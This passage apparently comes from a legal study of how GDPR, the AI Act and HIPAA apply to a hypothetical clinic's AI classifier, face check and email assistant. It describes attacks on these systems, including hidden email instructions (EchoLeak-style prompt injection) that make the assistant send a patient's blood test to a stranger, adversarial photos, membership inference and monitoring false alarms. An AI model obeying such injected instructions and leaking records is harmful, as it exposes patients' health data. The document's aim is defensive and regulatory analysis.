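In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about 510 euros). She feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the GDPR.

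The CJEU held in case C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inappropriate. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), this was the Court's first judgment specifically on those requirements. The Court reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". It added that the duty to demonstrate that measures are appropriate would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach.

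The Court also held that the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and that the woman did not have to prove that they were inadequate. National courts must first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and severity, and then examine whether the measures suited those risks. They must look at what the measures were, how the controller applied them, and what effect they had in practice, so a document describing the controller's intentions is not enough.

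The Court also said that judges do not always need an expert's report to decide whether security measures were appropriate, for example if an independent authority has recently reviewed them. If there is a report, judges may not automatically conclude from it that the measures were appropriate. A model developer's benchmark can hardly carry more weight than an independent expert's report. Caution about such benchmarks is sensible, since a stronger attacker has already shown one of Anthropic's results to be far too optimistic.

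Suppose an attack like EchoLeak makes the clinic's assistant send a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. In January 2025, when Aim Security found that flaw, the clinic might have shown that it had no reason to expect the attack and no way to prevent it. By December 2026, researchers had described the method many times, so a court could reasonably expect the clinic to have blocked external images or chosen a product that does.

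The clinic could not escape liability just because a criminal carried out the attack. The Court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), explains that a controller may have to compensate people for damage from a third party's attack unless it proves that it is in no way responsible for that damage. Fear that criminals will misuse one's data can also count as damage if it results from an infringement of the GDPR.

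The clinic's position is harder to defend because it can't call the attack unforeseeable. Anybody who deploys an assistant today can know that prompt injections sometimes work, whereas in an ordinary break-in the company often doesn't know about the flaw that the hacker uses. This difference, which a supporter of the ban could raise, doesn't justify the ban, because the court has to examine all the measures around the model, and some of them may work even when the model fails.

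### Less data and less power

A controller can compensate for a weak model by giving it less data and fewer powers. As a rough estimate,

records exposed per year = attacks per year × success rate × records within reach.

If the clinic receives ten malicious emails a day, it faces 3,650 attacks a year. With a success rate of 0.2% and access to all 20,000 records, the expected number of exposures is

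3,650 × 0.002 × 20,000 = 146,000,

or about seven for every record. With a success rate of 18% and access to only one record per task, it is

3,650 × 0.18 × 1 = 657.

The assistant with limited access exposes far fewer records, although attackers fool it 90 times as often. Under the law, severity depends on more than the number of records, and a single HIV test result sent to an employer can do great harm. But the comparison shows why the clinic should consider both the model and its access to records when judging security.

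AEPD recommends a simple limit of this kind, called the Rule of 2. Developers of the Chromium browser first stated it in 2021, and others have since adapted it to AI agents. An agent should not be able to do all three of these things without human supervision: process content that nobody has checked, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers any automatic action, so it also applies to an assistant that can change patients' files but can't send anything out.

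The AEPD's example of a forbidden configuration is an agent that answers email automatically, accepts messages with no guarantee that they are safe, and has unrestricted access to sensitive information. The clinic's assistant fits this description almost exactly. To comply, the clinic would have to remove one of the three conditions or have staff approve every message and every change to a record.

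AEPD describes the rule as a minimum threshold and a starting point, and the rule does not suit every system. The classifier needs the patient's photo, so the clinic can't solve the problem by withholding data, but it can have a dermatologist check results before anyone relies on them. The face check protects patients' records, so if it is easy to fool, the clinic needs a second login step, such as a code sent to the patient's phone.

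The ban therefore fails as a general rule, but a narrower version of the argument works. If attackers can easily fool a system that has wide access to sensitive data, and the clinic could cheaply restrict that access, the security is probably not appropriate. The clinic would then be infringing Article 32 even before an attack.

### What an impact assessment must cover

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, particularly if it uses new technology. The article lists three cases in which this is always necessary:

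- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

According to the GDPR's recitals, a doctor who works alone does not normally process patients' data on a large scale. A clinic with 20,000 records may well do so. The AEPD notes that AI agents are a new technology but do not always require an assessment, because the risk depends on the task and the type of agent. If the clinic has already assessed its handling of patient records, it should review that assessment before adding an assistant.

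The assessment required by Article 35 must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. Those risks include a foreseeable attack on patients' data, although Article 35 does not mention adversarial inputs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, expects the document to assess security risks thoroughly. Its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, lists data poisoning, model inversion, data leakage and model theft among the risks to assess.

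CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), a list of self-assessment questions, also covers adversarial attacks, model evasion and membership inference. CNIL asks whether both the provider and the user of a system know about the attacks on it, and whether anyone follows the research.

An entry such as "prompt injection: low risk, filter installed" would be little use to a court because it gives no likelihood, severity or evidence. The clinic's assessment could instead cover the following points.

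| System | Attack | Harm to patients | Possible measures | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | Altered or false photo | Missed melanoma, false entry in the file | Check by a dermatologist | Accuracy under attack, with the attacker's budget |
| Face check | Mask, printed photo or injected video | A stranger reads the record | Device attestation, second login step | Error rate for the most effective fake |
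| Assistant | Injected instructions | Disclosure or alteration of records | One record per task, approval of new recipients | Attack success rate, with attempts and safeguards |
| Assistant | Input that exhausts the system | Delayed care, no access to records | Limits on steps and spending for each sender | Time to recover in a test |
| Classifier and assistant's model | Queries about training data | Disclosure of a diagnosis | Hidden confidence scores, differential privacy | Results for the most exposed patients as well as the average |

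If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing the data.

### What three regulators recommend

French, Spanish and British regulators have each published lists of measures, but for different purposes. CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026) covers the development of AI systems, including fine-tuning, and leaves the security of deployed systems to later publications. AEPD wrote its guidance for organisations that use agents. The ICO designed its toolkit for audits of AI systems in general.

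| Attack | CNIL | AEPD | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Simulated attacks; telling users when the system performs badly | No measure specific to altered images | Limits on queries, monitoring of queries, less confidence information |
| Exhausting inputs | Documenting the expected delay and maximum capacity | Automatic cut-offs, hard limits on steps | Limits on queries, firewalls, recovery plans |
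| Prompt injection | Output filters, though not specifically for injection | Separating data from instructions, labelling the origin of content, limiting tools, checking inputs, human approval | Not mentioned |
| Extraction of personal data | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation, differential privacy, output filters | Separate memories, tools that detect data leaving, monitoring of long series of queries | Less overfitting, limits on queries, monitoring of queries |

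The ICO names adversarial examples in the title of one of its controls but explains only model inversion and membership inference. Its measures would hinder someone who sends the clinic's classifier hundreds of queries to work out a perturbation. They would do little against a silicone mask, or against a perturbation computed on another model, because both can work on the first attempt. Monitoring queries also has legal limits.

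CNIL concentrates on training data. It recommends checking where the data come from, looking regularly for signs of poisoning, and recording which version of the data each model used. It also repeats its earlier view that the model may not be the easiest target, and names backups and interfaces as more likely weak points. CNIL says the effort should depend on how the system is used. In its example, a system for medical diagnosis needs more robustness measures than one for trying on dresses virtually.

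The AEPD's guidance is the most useful of the three for the clinic's assistant. It describes instructions hidden in white text, poisoned memory, and data sent out in the web address of an image. It also calls for strict separation of data and instructions, which current language models can't reliably provide, although designs such as CaMeL come close. Ordinary software can enforce the other main measures, such as a list of permitted services, narrow access rights, and compulsory approval before a message is sent.

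The AEPD also warns against adding measure after measure without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". None of the three regulators sets a maximum attack success rate, so the clinic has to explain why the risk it accepts is low enough. Their guidance does not bind the courts, but a clinic that ignored a well-known recommendation would also have to explain why.

### The clinic, its supplier and the model's developer

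Suppose the clinic rents its assistant from a software supplier. The supplier runs the assistant on its own servers and sends the text to a model developer for processing. The clinic is the controller, the supplier is a processor, and the developer is a further processor working for the supplier. If the developer also uses the letters to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

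Each party's role depends on how the data flows. If the clinic runs an open model on its own computers, the developer receives no patient data and has no role under the GDPR in that processing. A website that gives the assistant a pharmacy's opening hours without learning who asked also has no role. A hospital that receives a blood test from the assistant is usually a separate controller. AEPD expects the controller to document each of these flows and the role of each recipient.

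Each party can prevent different failures. The developer can train the model to resist injections. The supplier chooses the model, adds filters and decides how the assistant connects to other software. The clinic decides whether to use the assistant at all, which records it may open and which actions staff must approve.

The legal duties do not always fall on the party best able to meet them. Article 25 binds only controllers, and Article 32 binds controllers and processors, so the developer of an open model may have no duty towards the clinic's patients even though it could do most to make the model resistant. The clinic cannot retrain the model but still has to show that the whole arrangement is secure. It can influence security mainly through its choice of supplier and its contract, since Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

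A useful contract would give the clinic access to logs, deadlines for fixing flaws, and test results that state the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. The AEPD warns that online services often change their terms and versions without notice, and it recommends that controllers decide when updates take effect. A hidden change can greatly affect security, as when one of Anthropic's safeguards passed requests to an older model that was less resistant to attack.

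EchoLeak is an example of shared responsibility. Only Microsoft could repair the flaw, because Copilot ran on its servers, but a customer that let every employee open every file made the possible damage much greater. In a similar case at the clinic, a patient could claim full compensation from either the clinic or its processor if both were legally responsible, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

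The nurse who approved the message should not take the blame for a badly designed system. The AEPD insists that a human supervisor's responsibility has limits and does not replace the controller's own care in choosing and designing the system, despite the temptation to hold the supervisor responsible after a failure.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act names these attacks directly. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

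- poisoning of training data or of ready-made components
- adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but its description of adversarial examples seems broad enough to include it. As under the GDPR, the measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the AI Act does not require an invulnerable system. Unlike the GDPR's duty, this one falls on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, and applies even if an attack involves no personal data. For example, Article 15 could cover an attack in which a sticker makes a factory's safety system fail without exposing any personal data.

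Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some forms of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

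If a provider has put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, further copies of the same model are exempt too. A provider might therefore hesitate to harden an old classifier against new attacks if the retraining counted as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

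The amendments also provide that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This will not help the maker of the clinic's classifier, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. But by August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws that offer equivalent protection can apply in place of the Act's requirements, which could affect medical devices.

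At the clinic, the classifier will probably be high-risk, since software that helps to diagnose cancer is normally a medical device that an outside body must assess. The face check probably won't be, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The assistant is also unlikely to be high-risk as long as it only handles mail and records. Article 15 would then not apply to the assistant, although it is the system most exposed to prompt injection, and patients would depend mainly on the GDPR for protection.

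This could change if the clinic used the assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first. That is a high-risk use, so the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties under Article 15. The amended Article 25 of the AI Act would require the original provider to give the clinic technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the clinic would have to prove without the original provider's help that the assistant was secure.

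## When an attack on a model is a personal data breach

An attack can succeed even when a clinic's security was appropriate. The clinic then has to decide whether the attack resulted in a personal data breach, often before anyone knows exactly what the attacker got. If it did, the clinic may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours and warn its patients.

### The parts of the definition

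Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data.

"Breach of security" is the hardest phrase to apply, because the GDPR does not define it. It seems to mean that a safeguard failed to do what the controller relied on it to do. This can happen without the controller breaking its legal duty, since the CJEU held in the Bulgarian tax case that a breach does not prove the security measures were inappropriate. It can also happen without an attacker, as when a nurse posts a letter to the wrong patient.

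An attack is a personal data breach only if one of the listed effects actually occurs. A failed attack is not a breach, although its input can still be adversarial because of what the attacker intended.

The data must also be personal. A thief who copies the classifier's parameters takes a trade secret from the model's developer. The theft can also be a personal data breach, but only if the model is not anonymous.

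### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification* classify breaches as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. One incident can involve all three, as when an impostor reads a patient's record, changes the allergies listed in it and deletes her next appointment.

A temporary loss of access to personal data can be a breach. The Board gives the example of a hospital that temporarily cannot open critical medical data and may have to cancel operations. It contrasts this with a power cut that stops a media company from sending its newsletter for several hours, which is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Planned maintenance is not a breach, because security has not failed.

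### The impostor and the obedient assistant

Suppose a stranger holds a mask up to the clinic's login camera, passes the face check and opens a patient's record. The face check, which exists to keep strangers out, has failed, even though the software showed the record after accepting a face, as its designers intended.

One of the worked examples in the Board's *Guidelines 01/2021* is a close parallel. A caller poses as a telephone company's customer and answers the security questions correctly. An employee then follows the company's procedure and changes the email address for the customer's bills. The Board treats this as a breach that the company must report to both the regulator and the customer.

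If the clinic also requires a code from the patient's phone and the impostor doesn't have the phone, the false match alone exposes nothing. If the impostor did log in but the clinic kept no record of the pages he opened, the clinic cannot safely assume that he looked at none. Even a first screen showing the patient's name and an appointment at a skin clinic reveals something about the patient's health.

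A hidden instruction that makes the assistant email Mr Weber's blood test to a stranger also causes a breach. The assistant had permission to open the test and to send email, but the clinic had never authorised disclosure to this recipient. There would be no breach if the instruction named a hospital already entitled to the test, because the disclosure would be authorised even though a hidden instruction caused it.

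The Dutch data-protection authority reported in August 2024 that organisations had notified it of breaches in which employees entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one case, an employee of a doctors' practice entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules. No attacker was involved in these breaches, so they show how regulators view unauthorised disclosure to an AI service but do not settle how regulators would treat an injected instruction.

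If a filter removes an email containing the same instruction before the assistant reads it, the clinic has had a security incident but no breach. An attack is harder to classify if the assistant opens forty records and software stops its message just before it is sent. Opening the records could count as unauthorised access, because no one at the clinic wanted it. But the assistant is the clinic's own tool, and no person has seen anything they were not entitled to see.

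The argument that there was no breach seems stronger, provided the data stayed where they were. The clinic should check whether the assistant copied the records into a draft, a shared summary or its long-term memory. If a receptionist then read another department's test results in the shared summary, there was an unauthorised disclosure inside the clinic.

### An outage, a demonstration and an inference

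Inputs that take a lot of computation overload a clinic's AI assistant and stop it from working from nine in the morning until three in the afternoon. If doctors can still open every record through the ordinary software, this is probably not a personal data breach, because the clinic has lost only the assistant. If the records system runs on the same overloaded server and nobody can open the records, it is an availability breach.

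How serious it is depends on what the clinic had to do in those six hours. In one of the Board's examples, ransomware locks a hospital's data for two working days and the hospital postpones operations, which puts patients at high risk. Rescheduling routine checks at a skin clinic is much closer to the newsletter case, unless the delay keeps an urgent biopsy result from a surgeon.

A researcher who demonstrates a flaw with invented patients or her own account causes no breach, since no one else's data are affected. Most of the published attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok were demonstrations of this kind. If a researcher opens a real patient's record to demonstrate the flaw, that is unauthorised access, even if she means well and deletes her copy, though her good faith lowers the risk to the patient. A tester whom the clinic has hired to look at that record is authorised to do so.

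The flaw is not itself a breach, but her report also gives the clinic reason to investigate whether someone else used it before she did.

The last case is the most uncertain. An outsider queries the photo classifier and infers that a former partner's photo was in its training data. If the developers trained only on patients with a confirmed melanoma, the inference reveals that he has had cancer.

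The attack is arguably a personal data breach because the outsider has obtained health data from the clinic's system without authorization. It should not matter that the outsider inferred the data from a pattern in confidence scores rather than reading it in a document. The Board's opinion on AI models likewise treats statistical inference as a way of obtaining personal data from a model.

The argument against calling this a personal data breach is that no safeguard obviously failed. The classifier answered ordinary queries through a public page, and nobody opened a stored record. The outsider may also have little more than a suspicion, since about half of the people flagged in the earlier example had never been in the training data, and the clinic disclosed nothing about them.

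Whether an attack counts as a breach might sensibly depend on the strength of the inference. If an attack identifies a patient almost with certainty, and membership in the training data itself reveals a diagnosis, the clinic would do well to treat the attack as a confidentiality breach. Calling every statistical hint a breach would stretch the definition too far, and the clinic would usually have no way of knowing that anyone had drawn the inference.

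### A false diagnosis in the file

A doctored photo can make a clinic's image classifier label a melanoma "harmless", and the software then writes that label into the patient's file. If an outsider got into the file and replaced a genuine photo with the doctored one, the clinic has had an integrity breach. It is less clear whether the same result counts as a breach if the patient uploaded the doctored photo himself to get a clean health certificate for an insurer.

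The patient's upload was probably not a personal data breach. The argument that it was one is that the file now contains false health data because somebody defeated a system that the clinic relied on. However, the patient was entitled to upload a photo, and he changed nothing that the clinic already held. The new entry was false from the start, and the definition mentions altering data but not creating false data. If this were a breach, every lie that a patient tells a doctor would also be one.

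The clinic still has a duty under Article 5(1)(d) to keep personal data accurate. It must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking account of what the data are for. This duty doesn't depend on a security failure or on anyone's intentions, so it also applies to the case of the patient who innocently photographed a mole under a green lamp. The GDPR's maximum fine for violating the principles in Article 5 is twice the maximum for failing to notify a breach.

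The CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy candidate's exam script, that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. Wrong answers do not make the data inaccurate, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. But the data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

By the same reasoning, the entry "the classifier returned 'harmless' on 4 May" is still accurate after the fraud comes to light, but the entry "benign mole" is not. The clinic may keep some record of the mistake. Under the ICO's guidance on accuracy, a doctor may keep a misdiagnosis on record because it explains the treatment the patient received, as long as the record makes clear that the diagnosis was wrong.

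Under Article 16, patients can demand that the clinic correct inaccurate data. Under Article 18, they can demand that it restrict its use of a disputed entry while it checks the entry's accuracy. Article 19 requires the clinic to tell those who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The man who deceived the insurer won't ask for a correction, so the clinic has to act without a request once it suspects the fraud.

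Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they are narrow for health data. Where consent is the basis, the patient must also be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Having a dermatologist accept every label without looking may not be enough to take the clinic's process outside Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

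A real check by a dermatologist also helps against evasion. A perturbation too small for people to notice changes the classifier's answer but not what the doctor sees in the photo. If the patient has painted over the mole, the doctor needs to see the skin itself.

### When the 72 hours begin

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. According to the Board's guidelines, a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach occurred.

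Suppose the assistant sends out Mr Weber's blood test result on a Friday afternoon. On Monday at nine, Mr Weber calls the clinic to say that a stranger has written to him and quoted the result. The clinic now suspects a breach and must investigate at once. At four o'clock it finds the outgoing message and is clearly aware of the breach. Its deadline is therefore Thursday at four, regardless of when the attack happened.

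A controller can't postpone awareness by investigating slowly. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Booking.com 475,000 euros for late notification. Criminals had tricked hotel employees into revealing their Booking.com passwords and then obtained the data of more than 4,000 guests. The company learned of the problem on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days late.

The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records are affected, the likely consequences, and what the controller is doing about them. If the clinic does not know all of this by Thursday, it can report what it knows and send the rest later. If it misses the deadline, it must give reasons.

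The clinic does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. This exception will seldom cover a leak from a clinic, since the Board advises in its guidelines that harm should be considered likely when health data are involved. It could cover the case of the researcher who opened one record, if the clinic has good reason to trust her assurance that she deleted it. In any case, the clinic must document the breach, its effects and the clinic's response, so that the regulator can check the decision later.

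The threshold for warning individuals is higher. Under Article 34, the clinic must tell patients without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. It must explain the breach in plain language. If a patient's blood test went to a stranger, for example, it would not be enough to write that "an integration anomaly affected some outputs".

The controller does not have to warn people if it had made the data unreadable to outsiders, for example by encryption, or if it has since removed the high risk. The first exception rarely applies after a hijacking, because the assistant decrypts the records to read them and sends out plain text. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

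The clinic's software supplier, as its processor, must notify the clinic without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. This applies even if the supplier considers the breach harmless, because the controller is responsible for assessing the risk. Under the Board's guidelines, the clinic is considered aware once the supplier has told it. A contract should therefore set a deadline in hours for the supplier and for any model developer working for the supplier.

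### An intruder with valid permissions

Suppose Mr Weber had never called. The clinic's log would show that the assistant's account opened a record and sent an email, as it does hundreds of times a day. Both actions were within the account's permissions, which is what access controls check. The log would show no broken password or unknown device, because the attacker never logged in. The email with the hidden instruction would look like any other in the inbox.

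Even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant sends 300 messages a day and an injection succeeds once every 50 days, as in the earlier example with a 0.2% success rate. Over 50 days, the assistant would send 15,000 messages, one of them malicious. A monitor that catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 150 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff would probably stop checking the alarms closely, as they do with frequent approval requests.

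Attackers who use genuine credentials can also go unnoticed for a long time. Between April and September 2023, someone got into many accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe by trying passwords stolen from other websites. The ICO found that 23andMe began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the stolen data for sale on Reddit. It fined the company £2.31 million in 2025.

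Better records would make a hijacking easier to reconstruct. The AEPD lists traceability and repeatability among the controls to design into an agent. For the clinic, this means storing with each action the text the assistant had read beforehand, the tool it used, and the exact recipient. Staff who found one suspicious message could then search for others that followed the same email. The clinic would also get far fewer alarms if they were triggered only by recipients it had never written to, rather than by every unusual message.

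Under the GDPR's recitals, controllers should have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. Poor logs may therefore put a controller at fault, although its 72 hours to report a breach do not begin until it becomes aware of one. A clinic that could not detect an obvious leak, for example, may have infringed its duty of security, even if it reported the leak promptly once a patient complained.

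### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Controllers must currently notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to result in a risk. Under the proposal, they would have 96 hours and would have to notify the regulator only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the threshold for telling the regulator would then match the existing one for telling the people affected.

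The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the position does not yet change anyone's obligations. The European Parliament must first adopt its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal in Parliament.

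The table applies the present rules to the clinic. If the Council's position became law, the clinic would use the last column to decide both whether to notify the regulator and whether to tell patients.

| Event | Breach? | Notify the regulator today? | High risk, so tell patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor passes the face check and opens a record | Yes, confidentiality | Yes | Probably |
| Hidden instruction makes the assistant send records to a stranger | Yes, confidentiality | Yes | Probably |
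| Clinic blocks the same instruction | No, if nobody received or saw the data | No | No |
| Patient's own doctored photo leads to a wrong diagnosis | Probably not, but the accuracy duty applies | No | Not under the breach rules |
| Outsider replaces a photo in someone's file | Yes, integrity | Yes | Yes, if it could delay treatment |
| Costly inputs stop the system for six hours | Only if staff or patients lose access to data | Yes, unless harm is unlikely | Only if care suffers seriously |
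| Researcher shows a flaw on test data | No | No | No |
| Researcher opens one real record | Yes, confidentiality | Perhaps not, if she is trustworthy | Probably not |
| Outsider infers membership in the training data | Open; stronger if near certain and revealing | If it is a breach, probably | Depends on what membership reveals |

The change would make little difference to the clinic's worst cases, because disclosing a diagnosis to a stranger usually creates a high risk. It would matter more for moderate cases, such as an outage that mainly causes inconvenience.

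The case for the higher threshold is that it would save controllers work and let regulators concentrate on serious incidents. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, would still require controllers to document every breach, so regulators could inspect the records of breaches that were not reported. But regulators would no longer learn of many small leaks when they happen. With new attacks such as prompt injection, small leaks may be the first sign that a method works outside the laboratory, and evidence about real victims is already very limited.

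The June draft would also have the Board prepare lists of circumstances where a breach is and is not likely to result in a high risk. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, the Commission's proposal would give the Board nine months to submit a list of high-risk situations and a common notification form. Such lists could resolve some of the doubtful cases in the table if the Board included attacks on AI systems.

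The Board has already drafted a breach notification form under the present law. Matheson's *EDPB adopt draft data breach notification template* (2026) reports that the Board adopted the draft on 10 June and consulted the public until 5 August. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that national regulators need not use the form, though most will probably do so, and that its relationship to the Omnibus is unclear.

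The Commission also wanted a single EU portal for reporting incidents under several laws. The Council prefers one entry point in each country and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Either could save the clinic from reporting the same attack separately under data-protection and cybersecurity law.

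Another of the Commission's amendments would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so fewer leaks could count as breaches. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the present definition.

The package would also clarify Article 22. Under the June draft, a company could treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would hardly affect the clinic's classifier, because a contract alone does not justify fully automated decisions based on health data.

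### The American rule for health data

In the United States, the Breach Notification Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. It defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing unsecured health information in a way that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. An impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the provider can show a low probability that the data were compromised, based on how sensitive they were, who received them, whether that person viewed them, and how far the provider has reduced the risk. An American clinic whose assistant emailed a blood test to a stranger would almost certainly have to notify the patient. A six-hour outage or a false diagnosis would not be a breach under this rule unless someone had also obtained or misused the data. The clinic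 would have up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients, and would have to tell the government within the same period if 500 or more people were affected. It could report smaller breaches to the government once a year. The 60 days start when the clinic knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so poor logs would not necessarily delay the deadline.

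## Where securing the model and protecting privacy conflict

Detailed logs would help the clinic notice a hijacked assistant, but they would be full of private mail and health data. Training a classifier to resist altered images can harm patients by making it reveal more about the photos it was trained on. Defences can also thwart people who try to fool a model to protect themselves from it.

### Reading everyone's mail to find an attack

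The clinic can scan each email for hidden instructions on arrival and keep nothing if it finds none. Repeated probing is harder to catch this way. Someone who uploads hundreds of nearly identical mole photos to work out a perturbation may send nothing that looks suspicious on its own, so the software has to keep some record of earlier uploads. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a similar reason for keeping prompts. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker makes small changes to a prompt until one works, and the pattern is visible only when the attempts are viewed together.

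The GDPR allows the clinic to process only the data it needs for a purpose (data minimisation) and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The clinic also needs a legal basis, such as compliance with a legal obligation. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), which concerns filters between employees and the web, says that the general security duties in Articles 5 and 32 should not by themselves create a legal obligation to install such a filter. It suggests legitimate interest as the basis instead, which requires the employer to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose traffic it inspects.

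The GDPR's recitals accept network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But processing health data also requires an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The clinic could argue that scanning its mail is part of managing a health-care service, which Article 9 covers, although the article doesn't mention security.

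CNIL lets the filter inspect traffic but advises against keeping the content unless the filter detects something malicious. This is a sensible model for the clinic's mail, but CNIL also recommends leaving traffic to banks, health sites and public authorities encrypted. The clinic can't exempt health matters because most of its mail is about them. The recommendation also expressly excludes tools that watch outgoing data, which the clinic needs for its assistant, and tools that protect public web applications, which it needs for its upload page.

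Keeping only flagged messages can also retain more harmless emails than malicious ones. Suppose the assistant processes 10,000 emails a day, ten of which are attacks, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The clinic would then keep about 100 harmless emails a day and at most ten malicious ones. Staff could quickly check the flagged emails and delete the false alarms, but they would have to read patients' emails to do so.

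### A year of log entries or a month of letters

In its general advice on logs, *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), the French regulator CNIL recommends recording who created, read, changed or deleted data, when, and a reference to the data concerned, and keeping these entries for six months to a year. It advises against copying the data themselves into the log. Keeping a log for longer helps to trace an intrusion, but intruders can steal the log and employers can misuse it. CNIL accepts up to three years in common cases where an organisation needs the log for internal checks against serious misuse, and sometimes longer for analysis after an attack, if the organisation documents its reasons.

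For AI agents, the AEPD recommends pseudonymised logs with expiry dates. It also suggests a "no log" policy for components that several activities share, such as the language model. The model's log would record the origin and type of each request but not its content, and the controller would keep any fuller record separately for each activity. The ICO asks organisations to look for long series of queries from one source, but gives no retention period.

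Model providers publish their own retention periods. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs by default, and customers need its approval to opt out. The other periods in the table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini developer service, and Google's cloud platform documentation.

| Service | What the provider keeps | Stated period in 2026 | Source |
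|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for developers | Prompts and responses in monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's service for developers | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged, and safety scores up to 7 years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 | Prompts and outputs | 30 days by default, including for most customers who had agreed zero retention | Anthropic |
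| Gemini for developers | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days | Google |
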